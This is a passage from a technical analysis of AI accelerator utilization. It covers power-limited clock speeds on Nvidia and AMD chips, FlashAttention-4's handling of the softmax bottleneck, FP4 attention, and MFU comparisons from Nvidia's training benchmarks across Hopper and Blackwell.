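where *P*₀ is the background power, *f* is the clock frequency, *v*(*f*) is the voltage needed at that frequency relative to its maximum, and *e* is the energy that one cycle of the kernel would use at the maximum voltage. The chip settles at the frequency where *P*(*f*) equals the power limit. A kernel that does more work per cycle has a larger *e* and therefore a lower clock. The voltage curve is flat at low frequencies and steep near the top, so the last few hundred megahertz are especially expensive.

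Once a kernel reaches the power cap, its running time is about its energy divided by the cap. Moving data then adds time even when the tensor cores never wait for it. Liu and colleagues found that, for an MXFP8 multiplication 8,192 wide, 17.9% of the energy in PyTorch's default kernel went to moving data in the background. They wrote a kernel that uses larger tiles to fetch less data. It took 0.6% more cycles than the best kernel in cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, but used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.2% sooner.

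Their measurements can also be used to estimate the highest FP8 throughput a B200 can sustain. The chip has 148 SMs, each of which can do 16,384 dense FP8 operations per cycle, so the published peak of 4,500 TFLOP/s corresponds to a clock of about 1,860 MHz. Liu and colleagues measured roughly 1,390 MHz in the first few hundred milliseconds of full load, when the board may briefly draw about 1,100 watts. Kernels ran 13–21% faster in that window than afterward, which implies a sustained clock of about 1,150–1,230 MHz. If the tensor cores were busy in 95% of cycles, a large GEMM would sustain about 59–63% of the FP8 peak, or 2,650–2,840 TFLOP/s.

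Because of the same window, short tests can overstate a chip's sustained throughput. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in FP8 takes about 1.1 trillion operations, which a B200 finishes in under half a millisecond. A benchmark that averages 100 repetitions after a brief warm-up can therefore end before the clock settles. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues ran each kernel for three seconds and discarded the first second. Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, also hides changes in clock speed because it locks the clock at a base frequency by default.

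Some published peaks assume a clock below the chip's maximum. The H100's published BF16 peak of 990 TFLOP/s corresponds to a clock of about 1,830 MHz, while *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) lists a base clock of 1,665 MHz and a boost clock of 1,980 MHz. With every tensor core busy, an H100 would reach 91% of its published peak at the base clock and 108% if it could hold the boost clock.

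Better software can recover only part of the speed lost to power limits. Liu and colleagues calculated the fastest speed that any kernel could reach on a B200 within 1,000 watts, and the best cuBLAS kernels averaged 86% of it. Closing that gap would raise speed by about 16% and lift the estimated ceiling from roughly 60% of peak to 70%. Their own kernels beat the best cuBLAS choice by 4.9% on the B200 and by 6.6% on the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with a 400-watt limit. The gain was slightly larger on Hopper than on Blackwell, even though Nvidia has had years longer to tune its Hopper library. Immature software is therefore a poor explanation for any drop in utilization on large GEMMs between the two chips, though it may affect other kernels.

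The newer B300, the server version of Blackwell Ultra, also slows down under load. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a stress test with grouped GEMMs, which combine the multiplications for many experts in one kernel. After eight seconds of conditioning at each matrix shape, the power limiter was active in 99.3% of samples, and the clock was between 960 and 1,174 MHz, depending on the shape. If the B300's peak throughput assumes about the same clock as the B200's, the chip ran at only 52–63% of that clock.

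### The values in the matrices

Power also depends on which numbers the chip multiplies. Wires and transistors use switching energy when their bits change, and multiplying a matrix of identical values changes few bits from one operation to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core* cites earlier work on an A100 in which a 64-bit GEMM drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones, and changing the distribution of values changed GEMM power by up to about 40%.

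On a chip at its power limit, this becomes a difference in speed. Lower energy per cycle allows a higher clock speed, so a benchmark that fills its matrices with zeros or a constant can measure a throughput that training never reaches. The speed gain is smaller than the power saving because a higher clock speed needs a higher voltage and some of the power draw is constant. *Supercharging Olmo-core* considers this explanation for timings that varied with the input values on a B300, but could not confirm it because the test timed only five calls of 19–32 milliseconds each and may not have reached the power limit. Liu and colleagues used normally distributed inputs, which resemble trained weights more closely than constants do.

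### AMD's three measures

AMD is unusually open about the gap between peak and sustained throughput. *System Speed-of-Light*, its documentation for an AMD profiling tool, warns that peaks calculated from the maximum clock may not be realistic for every workload. *Posts by Ben Sander*, a series on the company's engineering blog, distinguishes three figures.

Peak FLOPs is the hardware's theoretical maximum throughput. AMD calculates it at a boost clock of 2,100 MHz for both the MI300X and MI325X, and AMD (2024) and AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* list the same BF16 and FP8 peaks for the two chips. Max-achievable FLOPs (MAF) is the highest throughput a GPU sustains at any size in a tested range of GEMMs. Typical attained FLOPs (TAF), which Sander introduced in October 2026, instead uses a representative set of GEMMs chosen before the test and weights each by its number of operations.

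TAF is the better guide to training because a model's architecture and batch size fix most of its matrix shapes, whereas MAF lets the tester search for the shape that suits the chip best. Neither includes communication between GPUs or work outside GEMMs, so even TAF will normally be higher than a training run's MFU.

Sander writes that the gap between peak and MAF has widened on hardware optimized for machine learning, and he names software efficiency and frequency management as influences on MAF. AMD's design changes suggest why frequency would matter more. From the MI250X to the MI300X, AMD doubled the number of 16-bit matrix operations per cycle in each compute unit, its counterpart to an SM. Doubling the work per cycle raises the energy per cycle unless each operation uses half as much energy, and a chip at its power limit must lower its clock frequency to offset any increase.

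Independent measurements fit that account. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) tested the MI300A, which combines CPU cores with a smaller version of the MI300X's GPU. Its 228 compute units have a peak of 981 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,961 in FP8, assuming the same clock and operations per cycle as the MI300X. AMD's library sustained 581–601 TFLOP/s in BF16 on the larger square matrices, about 60% of the peak, and 1,050 in FP8, or 54%. On one of the two dies in the older MI250X, the library reached 146–152 TFLOP/s in BF16, or 76–79% of the die's peak.

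The MI300A's lower share seems to come mainly from the hardware, most plausibly its clock. The library is not the main reason, because its kernels came within about 2% of the highest matrix throughput measured in the paper by any method. The comparison may still exaggerate the decline somewhat, because a single MI250X die could have had more than its normal share of the power if the other die was idle, and the MI300A's GPU shares a package with CPU cores.

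Software can be a larger problem outside such a test. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1 Training* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports on five months of testing for SemiAnalysis and concludes that the MI300X's specifications did not represent the performance a customer could expect.

### B200 and B300

*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, October 2026) used power draw as a diagnostic in tests of the B200 and B300 on two separate clusters. The tests included several image-recognition models in BF16. The B200's power limit is 1,000 watts and the B300's is 1,100. A chip that draws nearly its full limit is probably doing arithmetic or moving data as fast as it can, while one that draws a third of it is mostly waiting.

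| Model (inference, 8 GPUs) | B300 speed relative to B200 | B300 power, share of limit | B200 power, share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 1.21 | 95% | 97% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85 | 57% | 65% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 53% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.18 | 36% | 76% |

ViT-Large is a transformer that spends its time in a few large GEMMs, and both chips ran it close to their power limits. In inference, the B300 was 21% faster than the B200 while drawing only about 8% more power. When Zand and colleagues trained the model, the B300 led by 16%. Nvidia did not raise the BF16 peak in Blackwell Ultra, so these gains came from higher utilization of the same peak. The B300's advantage may be smaller, because ViT-Large ran 14% faster on the second cluster's B200s than on the first's, and the B300 would lead those faster B200s by only about 6%.

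The other three models launch many smaller kernels, and the B300 was slower on all of them. Zand and colleagues could not tell whether the delay came from launching the kernels or from convolution kernels that Nvidia had not yet tuned for the new chip, but power was not the limit in either case. Because these tests ran whole models, they do not measure the share of peak that a single GEMM reaches. They do show that power limits throughput when large multiplications keep the chip busy, and that a run made of small kernels may never reach the power ceiling.

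Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026) measured FP4 GEMMs directly in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*. They used large numbers of low-precision multiplications to emulate 64-bit arithmetic on square matrices at least 8,192 wide. In FP8, the GEMMs reached at least half of Nvidia's peak on both the B200 and the B300. In FP4, they reached at least half on the B200, but less than a third on the B300 with kernels from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library. A recent version of cuBLAS raised the B300's FP4 share to 48% at a width of 8,192 and 52% at 16,384. The lower B300 figure was therefore mostly due to the kernel and far below what the chip could achieve.

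### Whether the ceiling has fallen

The table collects the sustained results. The B200 row is the estimate from clock speeds, and the others are direct measurements.

| Chip | Format | Sustained GEMM (TFLOP/s) | Share of dense peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X (one die) | BF16 | 146–152 | 76–79% |
| MI300A | BF16 | 581–601 | 59–61% |
| MI300A | FP8 | 1,050 | 54% |
| B200 | MXFP8 | 2,650–2,840 | 59–63% |
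| B300 | FP4 | – | 48–52% |

In BF16, peak throughput per package rose 2.6-fold from AMD's MI250X to its MI300A, but GEMM throughput only about doubled. Achievable utilization therefore fell between generations, without any contribution from memory bandwidth, softmax or communication.

Nvidia's specifications suggest that a modest fall in the utilization ceiling from Hopper to Blackwell is likely, though the direction is clearer than the size. Dividing a chip's power limit by its peak throughput gives the most energy it can use per operation while running at peak. For BF16, this is 0.71 picojoules on a 700-watt H100 and 0.44 on a B200, which is 37% less. The B200 can match the H100's ceiling only if Nvidia cut the energy of a complete GEMM, including data movement, by that much. Larger tiles and better manufacturing will have saved some energy, but 37% is a lot to expect in one generation.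 Establishing the fall would take sustained runs of the same GEMM on both chips. The BF16 ceiling probably rose from the B200 to the B300, since Nvidia raised the power limit without changing the BF16 peak.

Each halving of the format's width halves the energy allowance per operation, to 0.22 picojoules for FP8 on the B200 and 0.11 for FP4. Smaller formats also need less energy, because the multipliers are simpler and there are fewer bits to move, and this offsets most of the reduction. On the MI300A, a GEMM 8,192 wide ran 1.8 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while the FP8 peak is twice as high. Achievable utilization was therefore about a tenth lower in FP8, a smaller drop than the one between generations. The allowance is tighter for FP4 on the B300, because Nvidia raised the FP4 peak by half over the B200 with only 10% more power.

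Given these results, the worked example should assume lower GEMM utilization. If GEMMs on the GB200-like chip run at 60% of peak in FP8 instead of 80%, they take 18.7 milliseconds instead of 14, and MFU is 36% instead of 42%. With FP4 GEMMs at 50% of peak, MFU is 24% instead of 29%. This correction may be slightly too large for a run that spends much of its time on other work, because normalizations and waits for data use less power than GEMMs. If the firmware averages power over a long enough period, the chip can run the multiplications that follow at a higher clock.

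## Evidence from attention kernels

A GEMM runs almost entirely on the tensor cores, but attention also uses other parts of the SM to compute the softmax between its two matrix multiplications. Those parts sped up less than the tensor cores from Hopper to Blackwell, so if this kind of imbalance lowers utilization anywhere, it should do so in attention. Programmers recovered nearly all of the lost utilization in BF16 by redesigning the kernel, but they have not done so in FP4.

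### Two multiplications with a softmax between them

A transformer splits attention into parallel heads. In each head, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a vector of typically 128 numbers. The first matrix multiplication takes the dot product of every query with every key and gives one score per pair of tokens. Softmax turns each query's scores into weights that sum to 1, and the second matrix multiplication uses those weights to average the values.

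If a query's scores are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, and *m* is the largest of them, the weight on token *j* is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{z_j - m}}{\sum_k e^{z_k - m}}$$

Subtracting *m* stops the exponentials from overflowing. Each score needs its own exponential, and a head that processes 8,192 tokens has 67 million scores, or about half that many in a language model, where a token can draw only on earlier ones.

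The tensor cores do a fixed amount of work for each of these exponentials. With heads of width *d*, computing a score takes 2*d* operations and applying its weight takes another 2*d*. At the usual width of 128, that makes 512 matrix operations per exponential. Zadouri and colleagues list what each SM can do in one clock cycle:

| Per SM and clock cycle | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores, BF16 operations | 4,096 | 8,192 |
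| Shared memory, bytes read | 128 | 128 |
| Exponential unit, results | 16 | 16 |

An H100 can compute one exponential for every 256 matrix operations, twice the rate attention requires. A B200 can compute one for every 512, exactly the required rate.

Zadouri and colleagues convert these rates into cycle counts for one tile of 128 queries and 128 keys. On a B200, the forward pass needs 4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles of matrix multiplication and 128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles of exponentials. Reading operands from shared memory takes 768 cycles. The backward pass has five matrix multiplications because FlashAttention, the family of kernels they work on, recomputes the scores instead of storing them.

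| Resource on a B200 | Forward (cycles) | Backward (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| Shared memory | 768 | 3,328 |
| Exponential unit | 1,024 | 1,024 |

In the forward pass, the tensor cores and the exponential unit need the same amount of time. In the backward pass, shared memory needs 30% more time than the tensor cores, so the tensor cores can be busy at most 77% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the excess over matrix time as 25–60%, which is more than its tables show for the forward pass. However, the counts leave out ordinary arithmetic and register traffic, which also constrain real kernels.

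Even when matrix multiplication and softmax take the same number of cycles, the tensor cores can be left idle, because the second multiplication of a tile cannot start until its softmax is done. A kernel that did the forward steps strictly in turn would take 3,072 cycles on an H100 (2,048 for multiplication and 1,024 for softmax) and keep the tensor cores busy two thirds of the time. On a B200 it would take 2,048 cycles, 1,024 for each, and keep them busy half the time. Doubling matrix throughput per cycle would therefore make such a kernel only 1.5 times as fast, measured in cycles.

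The balance also depends on head width. Attention with 64-wide heads needs only 256 matrix operations per exponential, so a B200 takes twice as long for the exponentials as for the multiplications. In the DeepSeek-V3 model, queries and keys are 192 wide and values are 128 wide, which gives 640 operations per exponential and makes the tensor cores the limit again.

### From FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-4

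The first FlashAttention (2022) fused the three steps into one kernel that works tile by tile, so it never writes the scores to HBM. Without this, a BF16 layer with 32 heads and 8,192 tokens would write over 4 gigabytes of scores. FlashAttention-2 (2023) spread the work more evenly over the SMs, and FlashAttention-3 (2024) adapted the kernel to Hopper. FlashAttention-3 reports that FlashAttention-2 used only about 35% of an H100's 16-bit peak, while the new version used up to 75%, or 740 TFLOP/s.

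FlashAttention-3 does not run on a B200. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 for that chip, and it reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP/s in BF16, or 71% of peak. The best attention throughput per GPU rose 2.2-fold from one generation to the next, while peak throughput rose 2.27-fold. The gain would have been far smaller if softmax and shared memory had held attention back as much as the cycle counts for a simple kernel suggest.

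Both percentages are best cases. In *Optimal Software Pipelining and Warp Specialization for Tensor Core GPUs*, Soi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) initially measured about 645 TFLOP/s on an H100, or 65% of peak, for kernels that used the same scheduling ideas as FlashAttention-3. After further tuning, one of these kernels came within 1% of the official FlashAttention-3 on sequences of 16,384 tokens.

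The B200 figure is probably also higher because the test was short. Zadouri and colleagues averaged ten runs after five warm-up runs. Their longest forward test without a mask takes about 5.5 milliseconds at 1,600 TFLOP/s, so all 15 runs take less than a tenth of a second, which is too short for a B200 at its power limit to settle to its sustained clock. Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, timed a BF16 kernel of the same type on a GB200 over five-second windows, using the attention shapes of a video model. This works out to 1,360 TFLOP/s, which is 54% of the GB200's peak of 2,500 or 60% of the B200's 2,250. The two tests used different attention shapes, so power may not explain the whole gap, but a sustained utilization of 55–60% would match what large GEMMs achieve on this chip.

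Utilization can be lower with the tensor shapes used in training. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, Hu measured 0.501 milliseconds for the BF16 backward pass of one attention layer. That is about 690 TFLOP/s, or 27% of the GB200's peak, under FlashAttention's convention of counting the matrix multiplication repeated from the forward pass. MFU excludes repeated work, so by that measure utilization is 22%.

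### How the redesign works

FlashAttention-4 processes two tiles of 128 queries at once. While the tensor cores multiply for one tile, other units compute softmax for the other, and then the tiles swap. FlashAttention-3 already did this on Hopper, where the exponentials took half as long as the multiplications, so the schedule had slack. Blackwell has no such slack, so the new kernel keeps the two groups of threads from computing exponentials at the same time and competing for the same unit. It also starts the second multiplication when three quarters of a tile's weights are ready.

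Zadouri and colleagues then relieved the exponential unit itself by computing some exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units. Any exponential can be written as a power of two, and any power of two splits into a whole part and a fraction. For example, 2^−2.7 = 2^−3 × 2^0.3. The factor 2^−3 costs almost nothing, because a floating-point number stores its power of two in separate bits and the kernel only has to adjust them. For the fraction *f*, the kernel uses a cubic polynomial:

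$$2^f \approx 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f^2 + 0.0771f^3$$

At *f* = 0.3, the polynomial gives 1.23110, and the true value is 1.23114. The polynomial's largest relative error is about 600 times that of the exponential unit, but the kernel rounds the weights to BF16 before using them, and the rounding error is over 40 times larger than the polynomial's. After rounding, the two methods agree to within the last digit on 99% of inputs.

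The kernel computes only 10–25% of its exponentials this way, because each one takes several ordinary instructions and extra registers, and the ordinary units already have to find maxima, subtract and sum. At 25%, the exponential unit's time per tile falls from 1,024 cycles to 768, below the tensor cores' 1,024. Programmers cannot repeat this remedy indefinitely, because it uses spare capacity in units whose throughput has also grown more slowly than that of the tensor cores.

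FlashAttention-4 also saves work by skipping some corrections. Because the kernel processes the keys one block at a time, it keeps a running maximum of the scores. Normally, whenever a larger score turns up, the kernel multiplies everything accumulated so far by a correction factor. FlashAttention-4 keeps the old maximum unless the new one would change the scale by more than a factor of 256. The result stays correct because the numerator and denominator of the softmax carry the same scale, which cancels in the final division. A separate group of threads makes the remaining corrections, so the softmax threads do not wait for them.

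The backward pass was limited by shared memory, and two new features of Blackwell reduce that load. Its tensor cores write results to tensor memory, a 256-kilobyte store in each SM, where Hopper's wrote them to registers. They can also read one operand of a multiplication from tensor memory instead of shared memory. The second feature lets two thread blocks (groups of threads, each running on one SM) carry out a single multiplication together, with each loading only half of one operand. Using such pairs, Zadouri and colleagues cut the shared-memory time from 3,328 cycles to 2,688, only 5% more than the tensor cores need. One of the five multiplications sums over a dimension that is divided between the two blocks, so they exchange half a tile directly. This takes 384 cycles but halves the number of slow additions into HBM.

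Some of the gain came from a scheduling change that is not specific to Blackwell. A language model's causal mask gives some SMs longer jobs than others, and starting the longest jobs first raised throughput by 4–8% for standard attention on an H200, which uses the older Hopper architecture.

This recovery took time. Soi and colleagues note that a year passed between Hopper's release and FlashAttention-3, and that programmers again needed months to find a good schedule for Blackwell. Zadouri and colleagues released their first code about eight months before publishing the finished work in March 2026. In the meantime, users got very different speeds depending on their software. FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, but only 1.1–1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library cuDNN 9.13. Nvidia has since added many of the same techniques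 to cuDNN, and newer versions are about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

The delay may shrink for future chips. Soi and colleagues built Twill, a program that uses a constraint solver to arrange the operations within a kernel. Given the resources each operation requires, it rediscovered the essential forward schedule of FlashAttention-3 in 28 seconds and that of FlashAttention-4 in 19. Kernels the researchers wrote by hand from Twill's Blackwell schedule came within 2% of FlashAttention-4's performance on sequences of 16,384 tokens. But Twill can only arrange the operations it is given, so a person still has to choose the tile size and think of steps such as replacing exponentials with polynomials.

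### Faster exponentials in later chips

Nvidia has also sped up the exponential unit. In *Making Softmax More Efficient with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2026), Nvidia measured 4.9 trillion exponentials per second on a GB200 and 10.0 trillion on a GB300. Rubin's fourfold gain over Blackwell applies only to 16-bit exponentials. Nvidia gives a twofold gain for 32-bit exponentials, which SemiAnalysis points out is no improvement on Blackwell Ultra.

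The number format determines whether these increases are enough. The table below extends the cycle count for one forward tile to other formats. The last column is the highest possible utilization if the exponential unit computes every exponential and the kernel overlaps the two kinds of work perfectly. The Rubin rows assume 16-bit exponentials.

| Chip and format | Multiplications (cycles) | Exponentials (cycles) | Highest utilization |
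|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 100% |
| H100, FP8 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |
| B200, BF16 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |
| B200, FP8 | 512 | 1,024 | 50% |
| B200, FP4 | 256 | 1,024 | 25% |
| B300, FP8 | 512 | 512 | 100% |
| B300, FP4 | 171 | 512 | 33% |
| Rubin, FP8 | 256 | 256 | 100% |
| Rubin, FP4 | 128 | 256 | 50% |

At the usual head width, the exponential unit has been at least as fast as the tensor cores in BF16 on all of these chips. Blackwell Ultra doubled exponential throughput, which restored the balance in FP8, and Rubin maintains that balance if kernels can use 16-bit exponentials. With 32-bit exponentials, Rubin's tensor-core utilization would be limited to 50% in FP8 and 25% in FP4. No chip so far has enough exponential throughput to match its tensor cores in FP4.

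Blackwell Ultra doubles the rate of exponentials, and Nvidia advertises up to twice the attention speed, but its own benchmark with DeepSeek-V3's attention shows a gain of about 35% in the FP8 forward pass. If exponentials had been the only limit on the GB200, the gain would have been much closer to twofold, so other steps between the two matrix multiplications must take much of the time.

Rubin can also reduce the softmax work. After the first multiplication, it can discard two of every four scores, so softmax and the second multiplication have half as much to process. Nvidia presents this as a feature for inference. Discarding scores changes the result of the computation, so training with this feature would need separate evidence that models learn as well as they do without it.

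### Attention in FP4

Hu's work on FP4 attention tests how far software can get where the hardware is most unbalanced. FP4 has only eight non-negative values, so computing an accurate exponential and then rounding it to one of them wastes computation. Hu's kernel instead selects the value directly by applying a linear function to each score, chosen so that the result rounds to the right code as often as possible. One instruction handles two scores. The kernel computes the softmax denominator from the same rounded values, so the weights still sum to 1.

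On a GB200, Hu's kernel reached up to 2,998 TFLOP/s in forward attention, or 30% of the FP4 peak of 10,000. It could exceed the 25% in the table only because its fastest version bypasses the exponential unit entirely. On a B300, the best result was 3,159 TFLOP/s, which is 21–23% of peak, depending on whether the B300's FP4 peak is 1.5 times the GB200's or the B200's. The B300 has a higher FP4 peak and faster exponentials than the GB200, but the kernel ran only 6–8% faster on it for sequences of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, and slightly slower in one test with 32,768.

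The cause was that tensor memory had become the main bottleneck. When Hu replaced the softmax weights with a fixed tile, which gives wrong answers but removes nearly all the work of computing the weights, the kernel sped up by only 5%. Tensor memory has room for four tiles in each SM, and the kernel fills it with two tiles of scores and two of partial outputs. The weights overwrite the scores they came from, so the tensor cores cannot start computing the next scores there until the second multiplication has used the weights. Nvidia did not enlarge tensor memory in Blackwell Ultra. Hu tried adding barriers, rearranging the layout and using less shared memory, but none of these changes helped.

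FP4 still made attention faster, raising throughput from 1,360 to about 2,840 TFLOP/s in the five-second tests on the video model. Utilization, measured against each format's own peak, fell from 54% to 28% because the peak quadrupled while speed roughly doubled. These timings exclude converting the queries, keys and values to FP4. FP4 also reduced accuracy. On random inputs, the fastest version's output had a relative error of about 34% compared with BF16, though the error was often much smaller in the final output of whole image and text models.

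Training tolerates less low-precision arithmetic than inference does. Hu's training runs all diverged when they used MXFP4 for both the softmax weights and the values. In one, the loss rose from 7.0 to 16.3 within 25 updates. The version that trained stably kept those two operands in FP8 and used FP4 only for the queries and keys. Its backward kernel took 29% less time than the BF16 kernel, but preparing the FP8 gradients and related statistics took as much time as it saved.

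When FP4 was also used in the layers that produce the queries, keys and values and combine the heads' outputs, the stable version sped up a complete training step of the 8-billion-parameter model by up to 14% on one GPU, and BF16 MFU rose from 41% to 47%. In a longer test on 64 GPUs, the speedup was 11%, and the model's validation loss after 100 billion tokens was 0.09 higher than with BF16. So far, FP4 attention has raised training throughput modestly, with some loss of quality, and throughput remains far below the format's peak.

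### Attention's share of training

How much all this matters to a training run depends mainly on sequence length. For a model that draws only on earlier tokens, attention's share of the useful arithmetic is about

$$\text{share} = \frac{s\,h\,L}{s\,h\,L + N}$$

where *s* is the sequence length, *h* the combined width of the heads, *L* the number of layers and *N* the number of active parameters. The model in Hu's experiments has 32 layers, 32 heads of width 128 and 8.03 billion parameters, which gives:

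| Sequence length (tokens) | Attention's share of arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% |
| 4,096 | 6% |
| 8,192 | 12% |
| 32,768 | 35% |
| 131,072 | 68% |

The attention shares count only the unmasked half of the scores. Programs that count all the scores will give shares nearly twice as large at short sequence lengths.

Attention can take a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic if it runs at lower utilization than the rest of the training step. In a complete training step on one 4,096-token sequence, the BF16 backward attention kernels for all 32 layers took 16 of the 260 milliseconds, or about 6%, but did only about 4% of the useful arithmetic.

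Speeding up attention at this length therefore does little for the whole run. In Hu's separate paper on polynomials, further simplifying the exponential in FlashAttention-4 made the core of that calculation 1.9 times as fast but sped up a complete training step by less than 0.1%. The paper also reports tests of two attention variants on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One limits large scores with tanh, and replacing tanh with a polynomial doubled the speed of the forward attention kernel but made the whole step only 2.9% faster. The other uses a sigmoid instead of softmax, and using a polynomial there sped up the forward kernel by 7% and the whole step by 0.3%.

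Outside attention, Hu replaced a dense model's activation function with a polynomial and gained 2.7%, though the smoothed training loss ended 0.08 higher after 100 billion tokens. The same replacement in the experts of an MoE model gained 8%, with almost no change in loss. The activation kernel sped up by only 0.3–0.5% when timed alone, so something else about the integration must explain most of the 8% gain, which makes the result hard to interpret.

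At long context, overall utilization depends heavily on the efficiency of the attention kernel. If the other multiplications run at 60% of peak and nothing else takes time, replacing an attention kernel that reaches 71% of peak with one that reaches 35% would lower overall utilization from 61% to 57% at 4,096 tokens, and from 67% to 40% at 131,072 tokens. Developers commonly train on short sequences for most of a run and lengthen them near the end, so average utilization over a whole run is usually closer to the short-context case.

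## The same model on Hopper and Blackwell

Complete training runs include communication and idle time as well as GEMMs and attention, so they test the generation claim more directly than single kernels do. In Nvidia's own benchmarks, dense models train at about the same MFU on a GB200 as on an H100, while some MoE models have a higher MFU on the GB200 and others a lower one. On a GB300, MFU is higher than on an H100 for every model, but part of this increase comes from the 72-GPU rack. For one very large MoE model, MFU is lower on B200s in ordinary eight-GPU servers than on H100s.

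### Nvidia's benchmark tables

The main evidence is Nvidia's *Performance*, a page of benchmark tables for Megatron Bridge, the company's library for training language models. Each row gives the chip, the number of GPUs, the number format, the batch size, how the software divides the model among the GPUs, and the delivered throughput per GPU. Nvidia updates the tables every few months and numbers the releases by year and month. The newest, 26.08, lists only the GB200 and GB300, so comparing them with the H100 requires slightly older releases.

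Most of the figures below come from release 26.06. Those for Llama 3 70B pre-training, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-235B in 8-bit formats come from Nvidia's 26.04 tables. Neither release has an H100 result for DeepSeek-V3. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Nvidia, is the source for that row and the BF16 row for Qwen3-235B.

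Each cell gives delivered throughput in TFLOP/s, with MFU in brackets. The dense peaks are 990 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,980 in FP8 for the H100, and 2,500 and 5,000 for both the GB200 and the GB300. A GB200 must therefore deliver 2.53 times the throughput of an H100 to match the H100's MFU.

| Model | Format | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | GB200 speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | FP8 | 822 (42%) | 2,129 (43%) | 2,646 (53%) | 2.59 |
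| Llama 3 70B | FP8 | 734 (37%) | 1,861 (37%) | 2,355 (47%) | 2.54 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuning | FP8 | 710 (36%) | 1,671 (33%) | 2,083 (42%) | 2.35 |
| Llama 3 70B, LoRA | FP8 | 735 (37%) | 1,731 (35%) | 2,086 (42%) | 2.36 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | BF16 | 158 (16%) | 433 (17%) | 524 (21%) | 2.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | BF16 | 320 (32%) | 750 (30%) | – | 2.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8-bit | 250 (13%) | 840 (17%) | 1,035 (21%) | 3.36 |
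| Qwen3-30B | 8-bit | 203 (10%) | 936 (19%) | 1,041 (21%) | 4.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8-bit | 368 (19%) | 1,048 (21%) | 1,233 (25%) | 2.85 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 8-bit | 328 (17%) | 747 (15%) | 885 (18%) | 2.28 |

The Llama models are dense and the others are MoE models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training small matrices added to them.

### Checking the numerators and denominators

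For Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia counts 2.52 trillion operations per token on all three chips (each row's throughput divided by its tokens per second), so the differences in MFU do not come from differences in counting. Six operations per parameter account for 2.43 trillion of these, and attention over the unmasked half of the scores accounts for the rest.

However, the count can change between releases. For GPT-OSS 120B, it rose from 27 billion operations per token in release 26.04 to 33 billion in 26.06, at the same sequence length. That change alone would raise MFU by a fifth without making training any faster, so a fair comparison between chips has to use results from a single release.

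The peaks are also easy to get wrong. Wccftech reproduces Nvidia's dense FP8 figures, which agree with those above to within rounding. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* instead lists 10,000 TFLOPS in FP8 and 5,000 in BF16 for Blackwell Ultra, which match the sparse peaks. Using them would put the GB300's MFU on Llama 3.1 405B at 26% and make utilization appear to have fallen sharply.

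Only the Llama and BF16 rows use the same number format on both generations. In the other rows, the H100 uses FP8 and the Blackwell chips use MXFP8, which shares each scale factor among fewer numbers and so requires computing more scale factors. On Llama 3.1 405B, a GB200 delivers 2,129 TFLOP/s in plain FP8 but 1,976 (40% of peak) in MXFP8. Its MFU is therefore slightly above the H100's in plain FP8 and slightly below it in MXFP8.

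### From the H100 to the GB200

Pre-training results for the two Llama models are close to what would be expected from the specifications. The worked example, in which memory bandwidth set the speed of everything except the GEMMs, gave an FP8 MFU of 43% on an H100 and 42% on a GB200-like chip. The measured values for Llama 3.1 405B are 42% and 43%. Some of that agreement is luck, since the example's inputs were guesses, but a measurement now supports one of them. Yan and colleagues found that GEMMs take about 70% of execution time for Llama 3.1 405B, the same share as in the example. For DeepSeek-V3 the share was under 50%, which helps explain why that model's MFU is so much lower on every chip.

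Small differences in the table mean little. In release 26.02.01, Nvidia reported 1,956 TFLOP/s for Llama 3 70B on the GB200, or 39% of peak. Two months later, it reported 1,861 with the same listed settings, or 37%. The H100 was at 37% in both releases, so the GB200's small lead disappeared in the second.

The GB200's largest gains, on the two Qwen3 models in 8-bit formats, mostly reflect weak H100 results. For Qwen3-235B, the H100 delivers 250 TFLOP/s in FP8, but Yan and colleagues got 320 in BF16 from the same number of H100s. The faster BF16 run is the fairer baseline, and against it the GB200's 840 TFLOP/s is a 2.6-fold speedup instead of 3.4-fold. For Qwen3-30B, Nvidia used 16 H100s in two servers but only eight Blackwell GPUs, so the H100 run also had to send data over a slower network. That H100 result is also unstable, rising from 118 to 208 TFLOP/s between releases 26.02 and 26.02.01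 with no change in the listed settings.

MFU is lower on the GB200 than on the H100 in four rows. For fine-tuning Llama 3 70B, most of the drop comes from how Nvidia divided the work. Developers often split a model's layers among several GPUs in a pipeline, in which each GPU passes its results to the next. Some of the GPUs have nothing to do while the pipeline fills and empties. If there are *p* stages, each GPU holds *v* separate groups of layers, and each training step sends *m* small batches through the pipeline, then

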